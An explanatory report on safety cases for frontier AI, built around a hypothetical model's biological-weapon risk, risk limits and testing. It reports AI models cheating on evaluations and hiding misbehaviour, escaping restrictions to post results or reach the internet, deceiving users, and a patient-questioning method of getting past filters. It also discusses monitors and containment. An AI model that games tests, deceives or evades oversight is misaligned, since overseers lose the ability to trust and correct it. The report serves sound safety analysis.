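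In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that Heron would not help even if it were able to and nothing prevented it. For this hazard, the developer must show that Heron recognises and refuses dangerous requests, even when the user lies. That is hard to show because a well-behaved model can still believe a novice who claims to be a vaccine researcher. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Trustworthiness arguments suit hazards in which the model itself would start the harm, but the developer must then also show that the model behaves well even when it doesn't detect a test.

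Clymer and colleagues describe another type of argument, deference, which relies on other AI systems' judgment that the model is safe. A regulator would first need a reason to trust those systems.

Heron's developer would probably rely on safeguards and use the model's own refusals as an extra layer. If Heron wrongly answered 10 per cent of disguised requests and the filter missed 3 per cent, the developer might multiply the two rates and claim that only 0.3 per cent got through. That would be right only if the failures were independent, but a disguise that gets past the model may well get past the filter too.

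### The argument as a tree

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a tree, using a system called Goal Structuring Notation. Goals are the claims the developer wants to establish, and strategies explain how it breaks a large goal into smaller ones. At the bottom are the "solutions", which point to evidence such as test data. The notation is well established. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases that used it. Part of the tree for Heron might be:

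- Goal 1: For the next twelve months, Heron as described in the scope will not raise the chance that a novice makes a biological weapon above the agreed limit.
  - Strategy: consider each route in the hazard log by which Heron's help could reach a novice.
    - Goal 2: The log contains every credible route. Evidence: lists from two independent teams, and records of how people misused earlier models.
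    - Goal 3: A novice using ordinary accounts cannot get enough help to succeed.
      - Strategy: consider each safeguard the novice would have to get past.
        - Goal 4: Heron usually refuses to give such help. Evidence: refusal tests, including long conversations.
        - Goal 5: The filter stops nearly all the harmful answers that Heron would otherwise give. Evidence: the red team's report.
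        - Goal 6: Staff close a suspicious account before its user has a workable set of answers. Evidence: timed drills in which employees pose as attackers.
    - Goal 7: A novice cannot use a verified laboratory's account. Evidence: an audit of the identity checks.
    - Goal 8: Nobody can take the weights and run Heron without its filter. Evidence: a security review.

A critic could accept all the evidence under Goal 3 and still reject the goal. If the red team's attacks all asked openly for something forbidden, they did not test for a patient novice who asks forty innocent questions and puts the answers together himself. Neither Heron nor the filter would block those questions, and monitoring could catch him only if it looked for patterns across conversations. Goals 4, 5 and 6 could therefore all be true while Goal 3 was false. The flaw is in the strategy, which works only if the novice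 has to get past the safeguards, and he may never trigger them.

To repair the argument, the developer would need another goal, that the answers the filter permits do not together provide workable help. Specialists could test this by trying to assemble a plan from permitted answers alone. If they succeeded, the developer would have to either show that a novice could not have combined the answers as the specialists did, or tighten the filter, which would also block some students and doctors.

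The tree is useful only if the developer writes out the steps between claims and evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise *Safety case template for frontier AI* for supporting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence but no argument connecting the two. Their own tree starts with the goal that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It divides this goal into hazardous events, such as a model concealing its real aims, and then covers the controls during development, during deployment and afterwards. If Heron's developer organised its tree this way, the regulator could see more easily whether the developer did anything about the hazard before the model existed.

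### Evidence and confidence

Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to combine tests, mathematical models, expert judgement, and records of plans and procedures. All of these have weaknesses. For Goal 3, the most direct evidence would be a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model, but such trials are slow and expensive. Biologists can judge more quickly whether an answer would get someone past a difficult step, though they may have forgotten what beginners find difficult. Records of misuse come from real users but include only misuse that somebody noticed.

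Evidence of this kind can't prove a claim, so the developer should state how confident it is and what might prove it wrong. Safety engineers call a reason that would undermine a claim a "defeater". The forty innocent questions are a defeater for Goal 3. If the filing listed the defeaters its writers had considered and their answers to them, the regulator would have less work to do and could see how hard the writers had looked for problems.

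The developer also has to work out how confident it can be in the whole argument, which is the subject of *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). Goal 1 depends on Goals 2, 3, 7 and 8 all being true. If the developer is 95 per cent confident in each of them, it can be only about 81 per cent confident that all four are true, assuming the possible errors are unrelated. That leaves a 19 per cent chance that the argument contains a mistake, which is far larger than a risk limit of, say, one in ten million a year. The regulator therefore shouldn't take the developer's tiny risk figure at face value, although a mistake in the argument doesn't mean that an attack will happen.

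A safety case would have to state what percentage the developer means by words like "unlikely", and why the developer thinks its reasons are independent. Developers often express confidence in words. In its Risk Report, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about is "very unlikely" in its models. It supports this with four claims, two of which say only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" given a particular kind of evidence. Several weak reasons can together make a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the probability of misalignment starts at 50 per cent, and each of four pieces of evidence cuts the odds to a third. If the pieces are independent, the probability falls to about 1.2 per cent. If they all rest on the same assumption, they count as one, and the probability falls only to 25 per cent.

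### The complaint about finished models

Safety engineers try to remove a hazard before they try to control it. For Heron, that would mean asking before training whether the training data needed to include detailed virology papers. Leaving them out might make Heron less useful to medical researchers, but the developer would rely less on a filter. After training Heron on the papers, the developer can only try to suppress what the model has learned.

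Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases start too late. They object that *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) mentions steps during development but explores them little. They also object to its idea of a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the hazards at the next. They read the paper as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They think these arguments may matter more for more capable systems, because a company needs to be more careful with a system that is both powerful and hard to understand.

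The researchers they criticise have a reasonable reply. Buhl and colleagues tell developers to use an early sketch of the argument to choose safeguards, including what to leave out of the training text. Clymer and colleagues note that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. Hilton and colleagues could defend separate cases because a company makes separate decisions and needs an argument at the time of each one.

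They could also argue that evidence about development is weaker for AI models than for aircraft, so tests of the finished product have to make up the difference. An engineer who makes a wing spar thicker knows how that affects the wing's strength, but an AI developer that removes a thousand papers from the training data has to test the finished model to find out exactly which abilities it has lost.

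Feakins and colleagues are right that a developer should consider removing a hazard while it still can, and a regulator could require the hazard log to record what the developer considered before training. Their broader claim, that the methods of safety engineering would make AI safety cases stronger, still needs to be demonstrated, because their worked example illustrates the method with existing AI safety research and does not apply it to a real model from design to release.

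According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This seems plausible, because an employee whose job is to argue that Heron is safe will tend to conclude that it is. Haddon-Cave had a similar worry when he proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. A simpler precaution would be to make the developer file the strongest arguments against its own case, written by people who had no part in preparing it.

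### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) contains parts of a real safety argument. Anthropic sorts biological and chemical dangers into two levels. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, almost exactly the hazard in Heron's case. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare experts whose absence holds back the development of new weapons.

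Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so its case for releasing the model depends on safeguards rather than on the model being unable to help a novice. It uses the same expanded biological safeguards as for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For new weapons, Anthropic still argues that the model lacks the capability. Across its tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had judged to fall short of CB-2, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses behind that judgment. Anthropic reasons that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce experts.

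The card's summary includes other results but no conclusion from them about the risk from novices. In long conversations about biological weapons, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5. In tests of coding and computer use without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. A safety case would explain that this second result makes the safeguards more important, because the model's own refusals are a weaker backup, at least for coding and computer use.

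A regulator would need to know exactly which safeguards Anthropic means. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, so "the same safeguards" could mean the version before or after that change. The regulator would also need an estimate of how much help a novice could still get with the safeguards running, and the test results behind it. Finally, it would need to know who receives looser safeguards and what prevents an impostor from getting them.

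If Opus 5.5 did not improve on Mythos 5.1 in "several" of the disqualifying weaknesses, the regulator should ask whether it improved in the rest. Anthropic also held its judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", so any conclusion about Opus 5.5 drawn from the comparison is uncertain too. Small differences can also add up. If each of six successive models were 5 per cent better than the last at designing weapons, the developer could call every step modest, yet the sixth would be 34 per cent better than the original. Anthropic partly guards against this by testing each model directly.

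A comparison can also fail because the developer revises its assessment of the older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compared that model with Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low risk from misalignment. By September, after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. A regulator that had accepted a chain of comparisons would have needed to know which other safety cases depended on the old estimate.

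The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that the model looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology, and asked why Fable needed stricter biology filters if Opus 5 did not. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 had other limitations, such as misjudging how much work a task required. A safety case would have to show that those limitations would hinder a novice enough to justify the looser filter.

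For misalignment, the Opus 5.5 card relies on the August Risk Report, so the regulator would need both documents, including anything Anthropic redacted from the public version of the report. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that outside evaluators, including METR and the company Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The regulator would want to know which claims their tests support.

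### OpenAI's company-wide policy

OpenAI's framework supplies something close to an objective, but not the scope or the evidence for any one model. OpenAI assigns each model to a tier for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, although it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added enough safeguards. The framework sets no numerical limit on residual risk, so two reviewers could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether to release it.

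The 2021 baseline in the second tier is a good idea that Heron's developer could copy. If a developer measured each model against the best tools already on the market, a dangerous model would look harmless as soon as a rival had released a similar one. A fixed baseline prevents this, and it would also show the cumulative effect of a series of modest improvements.

OpenAI also commits to writing a justification for each model of why its risk is acceptable, as the EU's Code requires. That document would be the centre of a filed safety case. A regulator would need to read it to judge OpenAI's reasoning, because the framework includes only the commitment to write it.

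## How safe is safe enough, and what tests can show

A regulator deciding whether to accept the safety case for the hypothetical Heron would need a more definite standard than OpenAI's promise to keep risk acceptable. The standard could be a number, such as a maximum yearly chance of disaster. It could be a duty to keep reducing the risk until the next step costs far more than it is worth, as in British safety law. Or it could be a limit on what the model can do, which is what developers mostly use now.

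### Numerical limits

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the limits that regulators use in older industries. The table lists some of these limits alongside two figures that researchers have suggested for AI only as illustrations. One is from Buhl and colleagues, and the other is from *Affirmative safety* (2024), which argues that developers should have to prove their risks are below set limits.

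| Setting | Event | Unacceptable above |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion a year |
| AI system, Buhl and colleagues | At least 1,000 deaths | 1 in ten million a year |
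| AI and biological weapons, *Affirmative safety* | A major global security risk | 1 in 100,000, with no period given |

The British and Swiss limits on the risk of a thousand deaths differ by a factor of 100,000, so a regulator could find a precedent for almost any limit it chose.

The limit also means little until the regulator says what it applies to. Buhl and colleagues' limit is for one system, so if companies had fifty systems in use, each just under the limit, the total risk could approach five in a million a year. American space regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch, and replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together.

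The regulator must also decide whether to count the total risk or only the risk the model adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the added risk when the danger existed before AI, as it did with cyberattacks. But if developers may assume that their rivals' models are already on sale when they estimate added risk, each company can justify behaving recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

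Fixing a risk limit in advance stops a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable after discovering it. It also lets the company compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. But a company that cannot move the limit has a reason to understate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps towards an attack, so that nobody can adjust an answer to reach a convenient total.

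### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks to employees and others "so far as reasonably practicable", as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains. Specialists usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which HSE treats as the same test. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave a precaution out only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so a precaution that costs slightly more than it is worth is still compulsory. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that the company must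 subtract any savings, such as lower repair bills, from the precaution's cost.

Suppose Heron's developer could pay £10 million a year for biologists to review every suspicious conversation, and this would halve the chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. If the chance was 1 in 100 a year, the reviewers would save five lives a year on average. If the regulator valued preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit would equal the cost and the developer would have to hire them. If the chance was only 1 in 10,000, the benefit would be £100,000 a year, a hundredth of the cost, and the developer could probably refuse.

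ALARP therefore still depends on an estimate of the risk, though a rough one will often do. Its advantage over a bare limit is that the developer can't stop once it has met the limit. If a cheap change to the filter would make Heron safer, the developer has to make it, however safe the model already is. Many industries combine the two approaches. Above an upper limit the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, below a lower one the company doesn't have to do anything more, and in between it must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For British nuclear plants the lower limit is one death in a million per plant-year.

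Koessler and colleagues cite critics who call ALARP vague and say it stifles innovation, and HSE admits that the courts have given little guidance on what it means. This vagueness could favour AI developers. A month's delay to a leading model may cost its maker hundreds of millions of pounds, so a company could present almost any slow precaution as grossly disproportionate. A regulator would have to say early on whether sales lost to a rival count as a sacrifice under ALARP.

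### Capability thresholds

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework in which certain capabilities trigger stronger security and tighter controls on deployment. They use capabilities as triggers because a company can test what a model can do much more easily than it can estimate how many people the model will harm. But the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well everyone else is prepared. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and paid little attention to how likely that was.

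They recommend working backwards from a limit on risk. If the figure of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons is treated as a yearly limit, and ten novices a year seriously tried to make such a weapon with Heron, the model could raise each one's chance of causing a disaster by at most one in a million. Experts would then judge which abilities might raise the chance by that much, and the developer would set the threshold below them. The permitted increase depends on the guess that there are ten novices. With a hundred, it would fall to one in ten million for the same model. A safety case that reports only that Heron is below its threshold does not disclose this guess.

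### Testing for one chance in ten million

Suppose testers want to show that a system's failure rate is below Buhl and colleagues' limit. Assume that the system fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent, so the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If testers see no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that result would have a 5 per cent chance, which is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

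If a trial is one year of deployment, the developer would need 30 million years without a disaster. It could try counting conversations instead. Suppose Heron has a billion conversations a year, and one dangerous answer in a million leads to a thousand deaths, because most people who get such answers are only curious or would fail anyway. To stay under the limit, Heron could give a dangerous answer in no more than one conversation in ten billion. Showing that would take 30 billion test conversations without a dangerous answer, which is equal to thirty years of Heron's traffic.

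If Heron completed a million test conversations without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be three in a million. It could give 3,000 dangerous answers a year, and the yearly chance of disaster could be up to 0.3 per cent, which is 30,000 times the limit. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. It is much easier to show by testing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe, since a handful of failures in the first thousand conversations would be enough to reject Heron.

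Even these figures overstate what the test shows, because its assumptions don't hold. If the developer made its million conversations by rewording a thousand requests, the conversations are not independent, and the bound could be closer to three in a thousand than three in a million.

The test conversations must also resemble real ones. If one real conversation in ten million comes from somebody planning an attack, a random sample of a million has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The developer can instead test dangerous requests separately. A billion conversations a year would include about a hundred of them. If a dangerous answer to one of these requests led to disaster one time in a thousand, Heron could fail on at most one such request in a million. Three million attempts without a failure would show this, and a company could run that many automatically. But Heron's filter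 misses 3 per cent of test attacks, so the model would have to refuse almost everything that got past it. The calculation also depends on guesses about how many conversations come from attackers and how often a dangerous answer would lead to disaster, and no test of the model can check either.

The rule of three also assumes that nobody is searching for failures. An attacker who finds a trick that works can keep reusing it, however low the average failure rate is. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

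Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about software for aircraft and railways, where some requirements allow less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They imagined an observer who begins with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of failing within the next thousand. Testers who want an even chance that a program will run for a billion hours without failing must first watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

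Littlewood and Strigini then considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. A good record helps less than one might expect. If a company's methods have succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Even if ten earlier models had all met the limit, which nobody could know, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh did not. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can rule that out. Heron's developer would have to start a new run each time it retrained the model to block a jailbreak. Several kinds of evidence together give more confidence than one, but Littlewood and Strigini did not find the improvement dramatic.

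They did not claim that very reliable software is impossible. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned this from running many switches every day, and such evidence comes too late for anyone deciding whether to turn a system on. Heron might likewise be safer than Buhl and colleagues' limit requires without its developer being able to show it. If the law presumed models unsafe until shown otherwise, a regulator that demanded direct proof of meeting a one-in-ten-million limit would have to reject every model with dangerous abilities. Koessler and colleagues would for now let such limits inform decisions without settling them, which seems right. The limit is useful for deciding how strict the other requirements should be.

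A developer could also argue by comparison. Buhl and colleagues mention self-driving cars, whose makers often try to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Heron's developer might claim that a novice with Heron gets no further than a novice with a search engine, and an experiment can test that claim.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked alone, without written procedures, and made a common laboratory virus that carries a fluorescent marker. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet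 without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A company could not use these figures to prove that AI doesn't help, because there were only nine successes. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

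Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, they pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. However, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

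The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

A developer could fairly cite the trial in its filing as evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a large advantage in the laboratory, at least over eight weeks and after four hours of training in how to use AI. It could also cite the gap between the models' high scores on written biology tests and their limited help in the laboratory, which suggests that Heron's 60 per cent on troubleshooting questions may overstate the danger. But it could not claim that Heron gives no help, because Heron is a newer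 model, future users may be better at getting answers from it, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. The threshold worked out above would also require detecting an increase of one in a million in a novice's chance of causing a disaster, which no trial of this size could do.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Measuring the model itself is quicker than an eight-week trial, but the result can depend heavily on how the testers score it. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.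 On others, it submitted work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the figure above 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as nearly seven working weeks. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), but it also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

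Suppose a developer's framework required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. Sol would be under the threshold on METR's usual scoring and over it on the other two. The usual scoring suits someone who wants to know how much honest work a model can do, but in a safety case it may understate the risk, because a model that breaks into its own test has shown a skill that matters for safety. Less than two weeks after METR published its results, OpenAI's agents, including Sol, began the July attack in which they tried to find out how a scorer worked. A developer claiming that its model cannot do something should therefore report the result of every reasonable scoring method and rely on the one least favourable to its claim.

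METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. A filing could use that conclusion if it gave those reasons, but presenting 11.3 hours as the evidence would be misleading. The filing would also have to report that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, and said it might worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since that model might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

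### If the harm has no limit

Measuring risk as probability times severity causes problems when the harm is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". Any probability above zero would then give an infinite risk, so no safety case could pass. The calculation also could not show that a good safeguard was worth having, because halving an infinite risk leaves it infinite. Keeping a model off the market would fail the test too if there was any chance that the model would have helped prevent another catastrophe.

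Feakins and colleagues think ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") eases the problem, because it lets a company deploy a system once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety. This works only if the possible harm is finite. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is an infinite benefit, and no precaution is disproportionate to that, so the developer would have to keep adding precautions forever.

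One could instead treat extinction as a finite loss of about eight billion lives. An accident that kills a thousand people and has a one in ten million chance of happening each year causes an average of one death every 10,000 years. For extinction to cause deaths at the same average rate, its yearly chance would have to be about one in 80 trillion, and lower still if future generations count. This removes the infinity, but the resulting limit is even further below anything a test could show.

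Another reply is to consider only credible routes to extinction, much as engineers ignore meteorite strikes when designing most factories. That is reasonable if the developer has to explain in its hazard log why each excluded route isn't credible. Otherwise, a company could leave out its worst hazard by calling it far-fetched.

The most practical reply is to limit the probability of the worst outcomes, without multiplying it by anything. *Affirmative safety* gives an example limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control, which it says could lead to extinction. It gives the same limit for a cyberattack that threatens national security, although most people would consider extinction far worse. Clymer and colleagues' example limit for a catastrophe, 0.1 per cent, is a hundred times higher. The definition of risk does not determine the right limit, so someone has to choose it.

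### Who should set the limit

The developer knows most about its model and can revise a risk limit quickly. But it earns the revenue while strangers bear much of the risk, so it has a reason to set a lenient limit. Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with limits now, but regard regulators as "the most legitimate actors" to define them. *Affirmative safety* proposes that regulators choose the kinds of risk and the limit for each, and that the developer show it stays below those limits. Regulators may also have intelligence about who is trying to obtain weapons, which the developer would otherwise have to guess. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators typically set the objectives of a safety case, and that where developers choose their own, the reviewer should assess the choice as well as the argument.

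Much of the decision about how safe is safe enough depends on values. *Affirmative safety* suggests a maximum probability of 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democracy and 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons. Someone who fears dictatorship more than disease would set a stricter limit for concentration of power than for biological weapons, and no evaluation of Heron could prove them wrong. Evaluations also can't settle how much future generations count, or how many safe models it is worth delaying to stop one dangerous one. Elected politicians have a better claim to answer such questions than officials or engineers do, which is a reason to involve the legislature, although a number written into a statute is hard to change if it turns out to be wrong.

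In British safety law, Parliament set the standard with a short phrase, "reasonably practicable", which a court had already explained, and HSE writes the detailed guidance. An AI law could similarly name the harms that matter and state how cautious the regulator should be. The regulator would set limits accordingly and revise them as evidence came in, and each developer would propose capability thresholds and defend them in its safety case. American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals in the 1980s. An AI regulator has at least as much reason to do so, since most of the people a model could harm will never have agreed to use it.

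## When a filing is due

A regulator that has chosen a risk limit must also decide when developers have to show that their models meet it. Most proposals set the deadline "before deployment", but people use "deployment" for different events. Buhl and colleagues count releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, which would include Heron's developer having its employees write code with the model. In California, a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and lending it to an outside team mainly for testing doesn't count. The EU's duty to file starts when the model goes on the market. Under a law like California's or the EU's, Heron could therefore work inside its developer for months, with access to the company's code and servers, before a filing was due.

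### Five possible dates

A law could tie the filing to any of five events.

| Event | Hazards by then | Evidence by then |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | None at the outset. During the run, thieves could copy the weights or the model could escape its test environment | The training plan and data, security tests, results from earlier and smaller models |
| First internal use | The model could misuse its access to company systems, or an employee could misuse the model | Capability evaluations, and tests of the model's behaviour in artificial settings |
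| Limited release to selected customers | A customer could misuse the model, or the model could damage a customer's systems | Records of internal use, and a red team's attacks on the finished safeguards |
| General release | Anyone could try to misuse the model | Records from the first customers |
| Substantial change to a released model | A new tool or more training could add a danger or weaken a safeguard for every user at once | A long record of real use, but of the old version |

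The evidence gets better with each event, but more people are at risk by the time the developer has it.

The start of training could mean the start of pretraining or of reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and takes no actions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, often with software tools, and can do damage if it escapes its training environment. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI used a configuration fault to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

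Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose requiring companies to demonstrate their safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a capability threshold, regardless of these stages. They favour basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of ten is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Heron could therefore become much better at planning an attack while its perplexity stayed the same. The developer would also have to predict when a model was about to pass the threshold, or stop at intervals during training to check.

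### Harm before release and pressure to ship

The main argument for an early filing is that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Existing rules reflect this only partly. OpenAI applies its process for EU and Californian risks to released models and "in some cases" to models used internally, where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. California asks for summaries of internal risk, but not before internal use begins.

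OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder example. OpenAI told a model built to work alone for long periods to post the results of a test only in the company's chat system. The model instead followed the test's public instructions, spent an hour finding a gap in its restrictions, and posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already copied the method. The model gave away a research idea, which did little damage, but a model that published stolen credentials in the same way could do a great deal of damage.

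Thieves can also steal a model's weights before its release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says that no AI company had then reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A case filed on release day would come too late to improve the security of the weights in the months before release.

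Commercial pressure is another reason to file early. Once a company has spent heavily on a model and promised it to customers, its managers have a reason to read doubtful test results generously. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees warned OpenAI's executives months before the July attack that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw messages describing their concerns.

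OpenAI scrapped the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found that it deceived users more than its predecessor and went ahead on tasks without asking permission. This shows that a company can resist the pressure to release a finished model, although the circumstances made it easier. thezvi points out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the predecessor was less than a month old, and quotes a report that OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model for further reinforcement learning. The company therefore kept much of what it had paid for. Abandoning a base model would be harder, and a safety case filed before the company starts spending on one would avoid that choice.

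### What OpenAI wants to see before training continues

The safety documentation that OpenAI wants before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

For alignment training, the developer reviews its training data by hand and with AI agents, fixes tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and adjusts the automated graders to penalise cheating. It tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested and sets "blocking thresholds" for that recognition, according to The Indian Express. The graders must not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that is rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions from monitors.

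Containment covers the sandboxes (closed environments) where the model runs and the computers that host them. OpenAI wants developers to attack both repeatedly, using saved versions of the model in training, and to test every service the model could reach. It also wants developers to store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

The developer needs a monitoring system that catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour and sends urgent alerts to someone on call. If nobody answers within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn adds that a member of another team must look for weaknesses in the case and write a "dissent report", and the training team must respond to it. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each has a veto. The developer must also have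 a plan to pause all related runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

These requirements apply after pretraining, when the developer has a model to examine, so the case is less speculative than one written before training. But this timing means they don't cover the theft of weights during pretraining. thezvi considers the requirements far better than current practice but doubts that meeting them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

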